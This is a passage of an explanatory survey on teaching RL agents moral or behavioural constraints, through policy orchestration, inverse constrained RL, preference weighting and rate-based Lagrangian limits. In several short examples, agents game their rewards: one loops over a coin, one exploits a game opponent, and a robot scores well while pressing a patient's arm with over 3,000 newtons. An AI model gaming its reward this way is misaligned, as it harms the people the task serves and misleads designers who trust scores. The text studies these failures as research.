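Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with another trained policy, without human players. They trained it on the ordinary game with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, then made it act at random on 3% of steps to imitate human error. They recorded 100 demonstrations, and they note that real applications would need human ones, because a designer who could write down the penalty would not need to learn it. Dice Insights' *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter*, by contrast, reported that IBM had used games in which human players did their best to avoid the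 ghosts.

IRL used four features: dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. These are the events that the game scores, apart from the penalty for each step. The learned weights, each divided by 1,000, were 2.84 for a dot, 55.07 for winning, −970.59 for eating a ghost and −234.34 for losing. The large negative weight for eating a ghost shows that IRL had learned the rule against it.

Each policy then played 100 games. π_R averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best score of 2,144. π_C averaged 1,268.52 points and ate only three ghosts in total.

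### The jump at κ = 0.22

Noothigattu and colleagues then trained the orchestrator at a range of κ values, with 100 training games and another 100 test games for each value. They expected a trade-off between points and ghosts but found a sudden jump. The agent ate many ghosts when κ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22.

A short calculation explains most of this. IRL leaves the overall scale of its weights open, so Noothigattu and colleagues stretched the learned weights until their sizes added up to about the same total as the game's own rewards, which is 10 + 500 + 200 + 500 = 1,210. That means multiplying by about 958, which gives these values:

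| Event | Game reward | Learned constraint reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

In the orchestrator's formula, eating a ghost is therefore immediately worth

200(1 − κ) − 930κ = 200 − 1,130κ,

which is zero at κ ≈ 0.18. If nothing else mattered, the agent would eat every ghost it could below that value and none above it.

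The observed jump comes a little later. At κ = 0.215, eating a ghost had an immediate value of about −43, yet the agent still ate them, so the values of later states must account for the difference. Noothigattu and colleagues do not break the figure down, but one likely cause is the flaw in the V terms. When Pac-Man closes in on a scared ghost, V_R rises because the 200 points are nearer. V_C barely falls, because it is calculated as if π_C were about to take over and turn away. Most of the chase therefore looks attractive to the agent, and only the last step incurs the penalty.

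The jump is the same effect that a fixed penalty produced in the garden example. In game points, κ amounts to a penalty of 930κ/(1 − κ) per ghost. Raising κ from 0.215 to 0.22 increases the penalty only from about 255 points to 262, but the agent goes from eating many ghosts to eating almost none. A user who would accept one ghost every ten games could not rely on any setting of κ to produce that rate. For a total ban, the jump does no harm as long as κ is safely above it.

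The location of the jump is harder to find because it depends on numbers that demonstrations do not determine. The demonstrating policy lost a net 800 points for eating a ghost and gained 500 for winning, a ratio of 1.6. In the learned weights, the ratio is nearly 18. Both sets of weights lead to much the same play, which is all that IRL is designed to match, but the orchestrator also uses the sizes of the weights. If IRL had recovered the demonstrator's proportions, the same rescaling would have given eating a ghost a weight of −535, and the immediate break-even point would have been about 0.27.

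As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues also ran IRL on games played by π_R, and the distortion was similar. A ghost was worth about two victories in the learned weights, whereas a victory is worth two and a half ghosts in the real game. The researchers report that the best policy was still almost the same.

The value of κ therefore has no fixed moral meaning, for the same reason that Ecoffet and Lehman's credence-weighted sums depended on each theory's choice of units. In Pac-Man, the experimenters could find a good value by counting ghosts, but if nobody had stated the rule, a user would not know what to count. Setting κ very high would be cautious, but the orchestrator would then almost always select π_C. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn κ from the demonstrations too.

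### When the agent switches

For moderate values of κ above the jump, the orchestrator learned to use π_R until Pac-Man ate a capsule, π_C while any ghost was scared, and then π_R again. Noothigattu and colleagues made a video of an agent trained at κ = 0.4 doing this. They explain that Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is scared, so the agent can pursue reward without restriction the rest of the time.

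This routine was easy to find because the researchers deliberately limited the context to a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, to make the switching clear. The orchestrator's prediction for each policy is therefore a straight line in that distance. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the orchestrator can learn at most one cut-off at which control passes from one policy to the other. Such a rule is easy for a person to read, but somebody had to know beforehand that scared ghosts were what mattered.

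The explanation is also not quite right. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) studied the same maze and rule, and found that Pac-Man can break the rule from a state in which no ghost is scared. If Pac-Man and a ghost step onto a capsule at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it in the same move. The paper also describes positions in which every available move may break the rule, most often a corridor with a scared ghost at each end.

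These cases show a weakness in switching at the last moment. π_R determines where Pac-Man is when the ghosts become scared, and it has learned to value capsules because they make hunting possible. By the time π_C takes over, Pac-Man may already be trapped. The V_C term should discourage moves that lead into a trap, but a context that includes only one distance does not distinguish a corridor with two ghosts from an open junction with one.

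Neufeld and colleagues object more broadly that a log of which policy acted is not a justification for the choice, and that it's unclear how readable such a system would remain with many rules instead of one. Noothigattu and colleagues partly agree, saying that the two policies may themselves be hard to interpret. If a courier had rules about gardens, noise and children, a reader could not tell from the entry "π_C acted" which rule had mattered.

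### How demanding the test was

π_C alone already scored 93% of the most that any agent could get without eating ghosts, so switching could add at most about 100 points. The synthetic demonstrations are one reason for this. The main argument for a separate π_R was that demonstrators may be poor at the task, but this demonstrator had trained on the game's own reward and played well. A test with careful but clumsy demonstrators would say more about what the orchestrator contributes.

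An agent can also learn to avoid ghosts in this maze without demonstrations or a rule. Neufeld and colleagues trained one policy that could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, and so kept away from both, and a second, "hungry" policy that could tell them apart. They tested each with and without a supervisor, a separate program that blocks moves likely to lead to eating a ghost whenever another move is available.

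| Agent | Tested by | Games | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_C, from demonstrations | Noothigattu and colleagues | 100 | 1,268.52 | 0.03 |
| Avoids all ghosts | Neufeld and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,208.11 | 0.067 |
| Avoids all ghosts, with supervisor | Neufeld and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,216.67 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Neufeld and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,607.60 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, with supervisor | Neufeld and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,209.86 | 0.043 |

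The policy that avoids all ghosts was trained without the rule, and it came within about 60 points of π_C. The hungry policy led only because of the 348 points it earned by eating ghosts. Without them, its average would have been about 1,260, slightly below that of π_C. So in this maze, a policy specialized for reward adds little once eating ghosts is forbidden.

The differences in ghosts eaten are too small to rank the careful agents. If each ghost is an independent accident, three in 100 games is compatible with a true rate between about 0.006 and 0.09 per game, a range that includes the rates of every agent in the table except the unsupervised hungry one. An earlier test by the same group shows how misleading 100 games can be. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues reported that their supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100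 games, but in the later test, after more training, the same kind of agent ate 43 in 1,000.

Policy orchestration does not guarantee a low rate of violations. κ sets the penalty for breaking the rule but does not limit how often the agent may break it, and the orchestrator can hand control to π_R in any state where its predictions are wrong. A CMDP at least has an explicit limit that a tester can compare with the measured cost.

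IRL's biggest advantage in the test was that "ghosts eaten" was one of the four quantities it could use. The agent learned from examples that this quantity was bad, but the designers had already picked out the quantity the rule was about. If the courier's features include only distance and time, no number of demonstrations will teach it about gardens. It may instead learn to avoid the streets that happen to have them. Noothigattu and colleagues list IRL without handcrafted features as a next step, and others have since tried to infer the constraint itself.

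The errors in the demonstrations were also easier to handle than the ones people make. Random moves have no pattern, so they tend to average out over 100 games, whereas people repeat their mistakes and disagree about what the rule is. If half the couriers in a town cross a certain garden and half go round it, pooling their recordings gives a rate of trespass that may not match any one courier's. Noothigattu and colleagues expect this problem and propose keeping each person's recordings separate. The agent would then have a different π_C for each demonstrator, and its designer would again need a way to settle their disagreements.

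## Inferring the hidden constraint or value from behaviour

Policy orchestration produces an agent that follows a rule, but nobody can extract the rule and use it elsewhere. The learned reward R_C is the closest thing to a separate statement of the rule, but it also reflects the demonstrator's wish to finish the task. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, although two of them, Rossi and Mattei, helped design policy orchestration. They want the agent to recover the rule itself, so that people can inspect it and other agents can follow it in new environments.

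Most attempts to infer constraints from behaviour assume that the designer already knows the reward. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task is usually the easy part to write down. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and infers the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) review the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

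### Finding the forbidden cell

The starting point for much of this work is a method by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that demonstrators prefer better routes but do not always pick the best one. The probability of a route is

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z,

where R(route) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all the routes that are allowed. Forbidding something removes routes, which makes Z smaller and every remaining route more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any route a demonstrator took. The algorithm finds it as follows:

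1. Calculate how often demonstrators would enter each state, take each action or meet each feature if only the reward mattered.
2. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate that the largest share of expected routes would include.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until a further constraint would barely bring the expected routes closer to the observed ones.

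Without the stopping rule, the algorithm would eventually forbid everything nobody happened to do. Picking constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

For example, suppose a courier crosses a three-by-three grid with a garden in the centre. The courier starts in the middle of the left side, the customer lives in the middle of the right side, and each step costs 1. Nine routes reach the customer without entering any cell twice. The direct one crosses the garden in two steps, six others take four steps, and two take six, so Z = e⁻² + 6e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.250. Only the routes along the top and bottom edges avoid the garden, and each has a probability of e⁻⁴/0.250, or about 7.3%. A courier who cared only about distance would cross the garden on 85% of trips.

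Suppose ten recorded trips use the top road six times and the bottom road four times. The garden is the only cell that no trip enters. Forbidding the garden raises the probability of each recorded trip from 7.3% to 50%, which makes the ten trips together more than 200 million times as likely.

If all ten trips use the top road, the algorithm still forbids the garden first. Forbidding a cell on the bottom road would then double the probability of every recorded trip. On the scale that Scobee and Sastry use for their stopping rule, that is an improvement of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is above the cut-off of 0.1 in their main tests. So the algorithm would close the bottom road too, although the couriers may have taken the top road out of habit.

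Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with hidden bans on certain cells, colours and moves. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it found bans of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrations heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move even if it were allowed. They also learned a reward from walks across a space with no obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle placed there. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three passable cells as forbidden.

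The method does not allow for mistakes by demonstrators. If one courier crossed the garden even once, step 2 would remove the garden from the list of candidates, however many other couriers had gone round it. The original version also assumes that actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) removed that assumption.

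### Constraints as neural networks

Checking candidate bans one by one is impossible for a robot whose state consists of 113 continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network that scores each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, the Lagrangian method trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping the cost, defined as one minus the score, below a threshold close to zero. Then the network learns to score the demonstrations higher and the policy's runs lower. If the policy has found a high-reward shortcut that no demonstrator used, the shortcut's score falls and the next policy has to avoid it. An extra term discourages the network from imposing unnecessary bans.

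In one test, on a track with coins, an agent given only the reward moved back and forth over a single coin tile because this earned more reward than driving round. It stopped doing this when it was also given demonstrations of proper laps. In two other tests, simulated robots were rewarded for covering distance, which was easier to do backwards, and they learned from demonstrations not to enter the area behind the start. An imitation-learning method did equally well in all three tests.

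Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint learned with a four-legged robot to a much simpler robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as an expert that knew the rule. With constraints from two comparison methods, the new robots never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored it, because those constraints forbade too much.

The constraint can therefore be transferred, but it is harder to inspect than a list of forbidden cells. A designer can look up the network's score for any particular action but cannot read a rule from the network.

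### Rules that people sometimes break

Drivers break the speed limit to get someone to hospital, and most people think they should. Glazier and colleagues therefore learn soft constraints, which penalise violations instead of ruling them out. (Anwar and colleagues use "soft" to mean a constraint with a threshold above zero.) The method keeps the known reward fixed and looks for the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable when subtracted from that reward. The penalties are in the same units as the reward, so the method needs no trade-off weight κ.

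The method also gives a definite penalty for trespassing in the earlier garden example, where the shortcut's reward was 4 higher than the road's and demonstrators took it on one trip in ten, a rate that ordinary IRL could not preserve. In the model with random choices, odds of 1 to 9 imply a penalty of 4 + ln 9, or about 6.2. But this estimate depends on how random the demonstrators' choices are. If their choices are twice as sensitive to reward, the same behaviour implies a penalty of about 5.1. An agent that maximises reward perfectly will never trespass under either penalty.

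In the 2022 tests, the hidden penalties were 50 points, each step lost the agent 4 points or slightly more, and one move in ten went wrong at random. The method almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist when given 100 simulated demonstrations. The researchers then moved penalties learned on one grid to 50 others with different layouts. Agents that started with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started without them. Both groups also had 50 demonstrations from the new grid, so the old penalties supplemented new demonstrations but did not replace them.

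To compare penalties with outright bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden. Their formula gives an action with no penalty a probability of about 27%, so the figures can rank actions but are not literal probabilities. An earlier paper by the same team, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), combined the learned penalties with an orchestrator based on a psychological model of how people choose. In 100 simulated worlds, the orchestrator took shorter routes and broke fewer constraints than a weighted average of the two policies. The team had planned experiments with people but not yet run them. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) does use recorded human behaviour, in tests based on highway traffic datasets.

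### Asking people how to weigh several demonstrators

Couriers may agree about gardens but disagree about whether to stop and help a stranger. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses IRL to learn a separate reward from each demonstrator, and a designer can add an ordinary reward for the task. The agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards, and a person periodically compares two of its recent runs and chooses the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a range of plausible weights, and training continues with their average. The agent picks pairs for which either choice would rule out many of the remaining weights. A few comparisons are enough to set the weights, whereas policy orchestration required the user to set κ by hand.

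The first experiment placed six lost people and a fire extinguisher on a six-by-six grid. The task reward depended only on time at the extinguisher, while 50 synthetic demonstrations showed an agent rescuing people. A simulated respondent compared runs, preferring the one that saved more people and breaking ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers, the agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A well-known method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there after 1,000 answers. However, the comparison favours MORAL because the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

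The second experiment is more relevant to moral limits. An agent had 50 steps to deliver parcels, help people and clean tiles in a space with eight breakable vases. One demonstrator helped and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. MORAL mostly matched whatever balance of deliveries, help and cleaning the respondent wanted. Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had the respondent always prefer the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on. The weights on the rewards cannot be negative, so the respondent's answers could only shift weight between the two remaining rewards, which both discouraged breaking vases.

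In MORAL, a malicious respondent cannot override a rule that all demonstrators share, but the task reward can. When the delivery reward was included, agents that gave it more weight broke more vases. MORAL still adds all the rewards together, so delivering enough parcels can outweigh breaking a vase.

The choice of questions mattered too. With questions picked at random, 50 answers gave worse results than 25. Well-chosen questions gave slightly better results than randomly picked ones, even when 30% of the answers to the well-chosen questions were random. Every answer and demonstration in these experiments was simulated, and real people's mistakes are less random.

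### Learning what an agent values

The rewards in MORAL have no names, so a user sees how much weight each demonstrator gets but not what the demonstrator cares about. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from named values, such as comfort or sustainability. Their system first learns what each value means in practice from comparisons that record how much better one run is than another, not just which is better. It then uses IRL to work out how much weight a particular agent gives to each value.

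One test involved firefighters who had to balance professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences. With 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned meanings of the values ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly, and the estimated weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. The other test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and 7,000 comparisons per value. The learned meanings were almost perfect, but some of the estimated weights were wrong. For an agent with true weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The agent's predicted routes were still nearly the same, because faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel.

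Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask only for weights that give the same preferences, and the error is harmless in the same city with the same cars. It would matter if the drivers switched to vehicles that used more energy on fast roads. The figures are also a best case, because the agents were simulated and the researchers fitted the weights to the agents' exact policies instead of to a sample of trips.

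The method assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. Because it adds the values up, it also cannot represent something that is simply forbidden. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning the value systems of whole societies.

### When the same behaviour fits different rules

The Shanghai result is a mild case of the identification problem. A courier who never enters the garden may be obeying a rule, but may also dislike mud or be unable to open the gate. The three-by-three grid shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that a courier who dislikes the garden loses an extra 5 points by crossing it.

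| Courier | Trips through the garden, at 1 point per step | Trips through the garden, at 5 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| No rule or dislike | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Dislikes the garden | 4% | 99% |
| Forbidden to enter | 0% | 0% |
| Unable to enter | 0% | 0% |

On ordinary trips, the courier who dislikes the garden has a 68% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. A hundred trips would probably be enough to distinguish this dislike from a constraint, but if the dislike were worth 10 points, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing no crossing in a hundred trips.

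We can't tell the last two couriers apart, however many trips we observe. Scobee and Sastry deliberately define a constraint to cover both. Their example is a car that stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and accelerates at no more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what that car will do, but someone who applies the constraints to a more powerful car should keep the speed limit and drop the acceleration limit. Confusing the two kinds of constraint therefore does harm when constraints are reused, and reuse was one of the main reasons for inferring them.

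Demonstrations also give no information about places that nobody had a reason to visit. Glazier and colleagues give the example of blocked cells in a corner that no sensible route goes near. Their method would find no constraint there, so they did not count missed constraints in the 2022 tests. Other methods make the opposite mistake and forbid places because nobody went there, as in the example with the bottom road. A missed constraint is the more dangerous error for an agent that pursues reward, because the agent may find a high-reward route that no demonstrator considered. Recordings of forbidden behaviour would help but are often unavailable, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) is an attempt to do without them.

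### Varied tasks and better questions

One remedy is to watch people who want different things. If some couriers have customers on the bottom road, their trips show that it is open. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed ten runs by an agent that preferred grass with ten by an agent that preferred rocks. Neither agent was allowed to enter water. Their algorithm, which isn't given the rewards beforehand, sorts the runs into groups, learns a reward for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share.

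On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues' algorithm had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. Telling the two kinds of agent apart seems to have contributed little to this accuracy. When the algorithm had to treat all the runs as coming from one kind of agent, the error was still 0.027, against 0.023 with two kinds. Even with two kinds, about 13% of the cells it forbade were actually allowed. Shah and colleagues also warn that if the cut-off for adding a constraint is too low, the algorithm will forbid cells that the agents merely disliked.

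Changing the stakes distinguishes dislikes from bans more directly. In the table, when the penalty for each step rises from 1 point to 5, the courier who dislikes the garden crosses it on almost every trip, while the courier who is forbidden to enter still goes round. But people also break real rules when enough is at stake, as the drivers rushing to hospital do. A courier who crosses the garden only in an emergency may mildly dislike it or may be following a rule with an exception for emergencies.

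Questions can fill some of the gaps that behaviour leaves. MORAL's questions only compare runs its current policy produces, and the answers only determine how to weigh rewards it has already learned. Peschl and colleagues suggest a separate policy for exploring, so that the questions could cover a wider range of behaviour. Even then, a person's preference for the run that goes round the garden would not show whether crossing it is forbidden. It would be more informative to ask the courier whether the gate opens and, if it does, whether couriers are allowed through.

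## Writing limits directly as permitted rates of behaviour

Sometimes a designer already knows the rule, so nobody has to infer it from other couriers' trips. A video-game designer may want a character to jump over obstacles but not to hop all the way across the map. In an article for the game company Ubisoft, where the two lead researchers worked as interns, Roy and colleagues show a character that learned to reach its goal but hopped across the map for no reason and kept swinging its view from side to side. Another agent, trained to play the combat game *For Honor*, learned to exploit a weakness in its computer-controlled opponent by running away and then ambushing it, which the designer had not intended.

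A designer can easily decide that a character may jump 10% of the time, but it is much harder to know how many points to deduct for each jump so that training produces that rate. Roy and colleagues therefore have the designer set the rate, and they use the Lagrangian method to find the penalty.

### The search for a penalty

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed research on self-driving cars. In all eight publications that explained how the rewards were designed, researchers had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Kim, Oh and colleagues write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) that this tuning often takes several months for walking robots, whose rewards often have ten or more terms.

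Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search grows. Their test world, the Arena, is a small map with a goal tile, patches of lava and a visible marker. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and small amounts for getting closer to it. The designer also wants it to look at the marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of the lava 99% of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. In this first experiment, the agent received a fixed penalty for each step in which it broke a requirement. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for every combination for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task).

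| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so every penalty made the agent look often enough, and only the largest ones hurt performance. Lava often lies in the agent's way, and with both requirements, most agents either walked through it or did badly at the task. Only two agents succeeded, one with penalties of 0.1 and 2 and the other with 0.25 and 1. Testing the same range of penalties for five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

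However, the grid search ran each combination only once, and neighbouring penalties differed by a factor of about two on average, so it may have missed good settings in between. An experienced designer would also use a smarter method than grid search.

Even a single penalty can be hard to set. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The Lagrangian method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for its multiplier. They concede that a finer search might well find a suitable penalty. Their main point is that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size only leads to a poor solution of the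 original one.

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. They write a reward function as a short program, train an agent on it, study the results and revise the program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and warns that high scores can hide bad behaviour. Nine of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl like a human earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two people who rated them judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even with this automation, somebody still has to specify how hard the robot may press.

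### Why an indicator cost gives a rate

A CMDP replaces the penalty with a threshold, which can be just as hard to choose. If the cost is a discounted sum of forces, few people will know whether 40 is a lot. Roy and colleagues mention a group that had to train an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical before it could set its thresholds.

They avoid this step by using only indicator costs. An indicator cost is 1 at any step where a named behaviour occurs and 0 at any other step. The expected value of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If P_t is the probability that the behaviour occurs at step t, the expected total cost is therefore

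J_C(π) = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … + γᵀP_T,

where T is the last step. Dividing by the sum of the discount weights,

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ,

turns this total into a weighted average of the probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d then means that the behaviour's average rate may not exceed d/Z, and the designer can choose this rate directly.

Suppose a character may jump 10% of the time. In a long run with γ = 0.9, Z is about 10, so the threshold on the original cost would be 1. With γ = 0.99, Z is about 100 and the threshold would be 10. Roy and colleagues used these two discount factors in their two game worlds, but a designer who sets the limit as a rate can write 10% in both.

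The discounted average gives most weight to the start of a run. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight. Designers rarely intend this, so the algorithm checks the limit against a plain average over recent steps (2,000 in the Arena). It still discounts future costs when it improves the policy.

An indicator can also express a requirement to do something. Looking at the marker at least 90% of the time is the same as looking away from it at most 10% of the time, so the designer only has to swap the indicator's 1s and 0s. Changing a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because an agent that receives a bonus at every step may put off finishing, while one that is penalised at every step may try to end the run early.

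The designer must still choose carefully what the rate is a share of. These rates count steps, but a rule about couriers would more naturally count trips. If a trip takes 100 steps and crossing a garden takes five, a courier who may spend 1% of steps in gardens can cross one on every fifth trip. A slower courier, whose trips take 200 steps, could cross a garden on two trips in five under the same limit. To limit trespassing to 1% of trips, the designer would need an indicator that records once per trip whether the courier trespassed.

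### Normalised multipliers

If an agent takes a long time to discover how to comply with a constraint, the multiplier can become so large that each update changes the policy drastically and training breaks down. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Each of the K constraints has a parameter z_k, which rises when the agent breaks the constraint and falls when it complies. The main reward gets the weight λ₀, which is whatever the constraints leave over, and the dummy parameter a₀ ensures that some weight is left.

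Suppose two constraints have parameters 2 and 0, and the dummy parameter for the task is also 0. The three exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. The first constraint therefore gets a weight of about 0.79, while the second constraint and the task each get about 0.11. The first constraint's weight is about 7.4 times the task's. If its parameter rose to 10, that ratio would be about 22,000, but the weight itself would still be below 1, so a constraint can dominate training without making the updates ever larger.

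Roy and colleagues tested this by giving an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced it with a rule the agent could follow and trained the agent for another 2.5 million. Without normalisation, the multiplier grew throughout the first phase, the agent's estimates of future rewards and costs diverged, and its performance collapsed. With normalisation, the multiplier and the errors in the estimates stayed bounded. This is an extreme case, but a designer who sets several limits at once may not know whether an agent can meet them all. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful sign that a constraint is impossible. With normalised multipliers, the designer would instead have to watch for a weight that stays close to 1.

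Normalisation makes the weights compete, so raising one lowers the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the technique, mentions this drawback. If an agent is breaking five constraints and each has a parameter of 2, each constraint gets a weight of about 0.19 and the task gets less than 0.03.

### Success as a constraint

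An agent with so little weight on its task may learn to obey every rule and do nothing else. A character that stands still on safe ground and faces the marker breaks no rule about lava, speed or jumping. Once it complies, the constraints' weights fall and the task's weight recovers. But to learn the way to the goal, the agent has to try new movements, many of which will take it into the lava or make it look away from the marker. Each time, the constraints' weights rise again and the agent goes back to standing still.

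Roy and colleagues' first remedy is a success constraint, which requires the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Like the other constraints, it gains weight while the agent falls short. But success is all-or-nothing, so an agent that has never reached the goal has no indication of whether it is getting closer.

The main reward contains this information because it includes small amounts for progress. The second remedy, the bootstrap constraint, therefore gives the main reward either its own weight λ₀ or the success constraint's weight at each update, whichever is larger. If the agent is breaking five behavioural constraints and the success constraint, and all six parameters are 2, each constraint has a weight of 0.16 and λ₀ is only 0.02. The bootstrap constraint then raises the weight on the main reward about sevenfold. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the success constraint's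 parameter falls and λ₀ can become the larger weight again, so the agent still tries to earn as much reward as the limits allow.

The bootstrap constraint lets the agent temporarily break rules to make progress, but it doesn't change the thresholds that the final policy must meet. Roy and colleagues contrast this with a method that makes a constraint soft if the agent violates it for long enough.

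A success constraint also gives the task the same status as the rules. Suppose a courier must deliver 99% of its parcels and may never enter a garden, but 5% of the parcels go to houses that can be reached only through one. No policy can satisfy both constraints, and the method provides no principle for choosing which to relax. In a game, the designer can lower the success threshold. If the rule is a moral one, the designer should decide beforehand to relax the delivery target rather than the rule.

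### Results in the Arena and OpenWorld

Roy and colleagues tested the full method in the Arena and in OpenWorld, a much larger map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The thresholds were as follows:

| | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
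| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Below minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |

In the Arena, they first imposed the five behavioural limits one at a time, without a success constraint. For each limit, they trained five agents for 3 million steps each, varying only the random starting point. The agents learned to do the task within each limit. The limit on jumping hardly slowed them down, but the limit on lava made the task much harder.

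They then imposed all five limits together and trained for 10 million steps, again with five agents for each version of the method:

- Agents without any constraints learned the task very quickly and broke all five limits.
- Agents with the five limits obeyed them but failed at the task entirely.
- Agents that also had the success constraint eventually reached the goal and met every limit.
- Agents with the bootstrap constraint did the same but learned the task much faster.

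The bootstrap version also worked with a second learning algorithm, so the result does not depend on the first one.

The second group is the most instructive for training an agent to follow many rules. Its agents had learned to stay within each limit separately, but that did not prepare them for all five at once. Testing moral rules one at a time could be misleading for the same reason.

It may have helped that the agents could observe how often they had already shown each behaviour in the current episode and how much time was left. A character that had used up its allowance of jumps could therefore stay on the ground for the rest of the episode. Roy and colleagues did not test how much this information contributed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gave their agents similar information by making the multiplier part of the state.

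The checks during training were too short to confirm the strictest thresholds. Each agent played ten episodes per check, or 50 for a group of five. If the true success rate were 95%, all 50 episodes would still succeed about 8% of the time, so a single check cannot reliably distinguish 95% from the required 99%. Repeated good results are stronger evidence, but a designer would want a longer test before releasing the character.

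In OpenWorld, training took up to 50 million steps. The agent again learned the task and respected its four behavioural limits, but Roy and colleagues do not state how many agents they trained there, so it's unclear how reliably this happens. Compliance with the lava limit was also hard to measure. The algorithm estimated each rate from 5,000 steps, and the 0.1% limit allowed only five of those in lava, so one short walk through it could put the agent over the limit.

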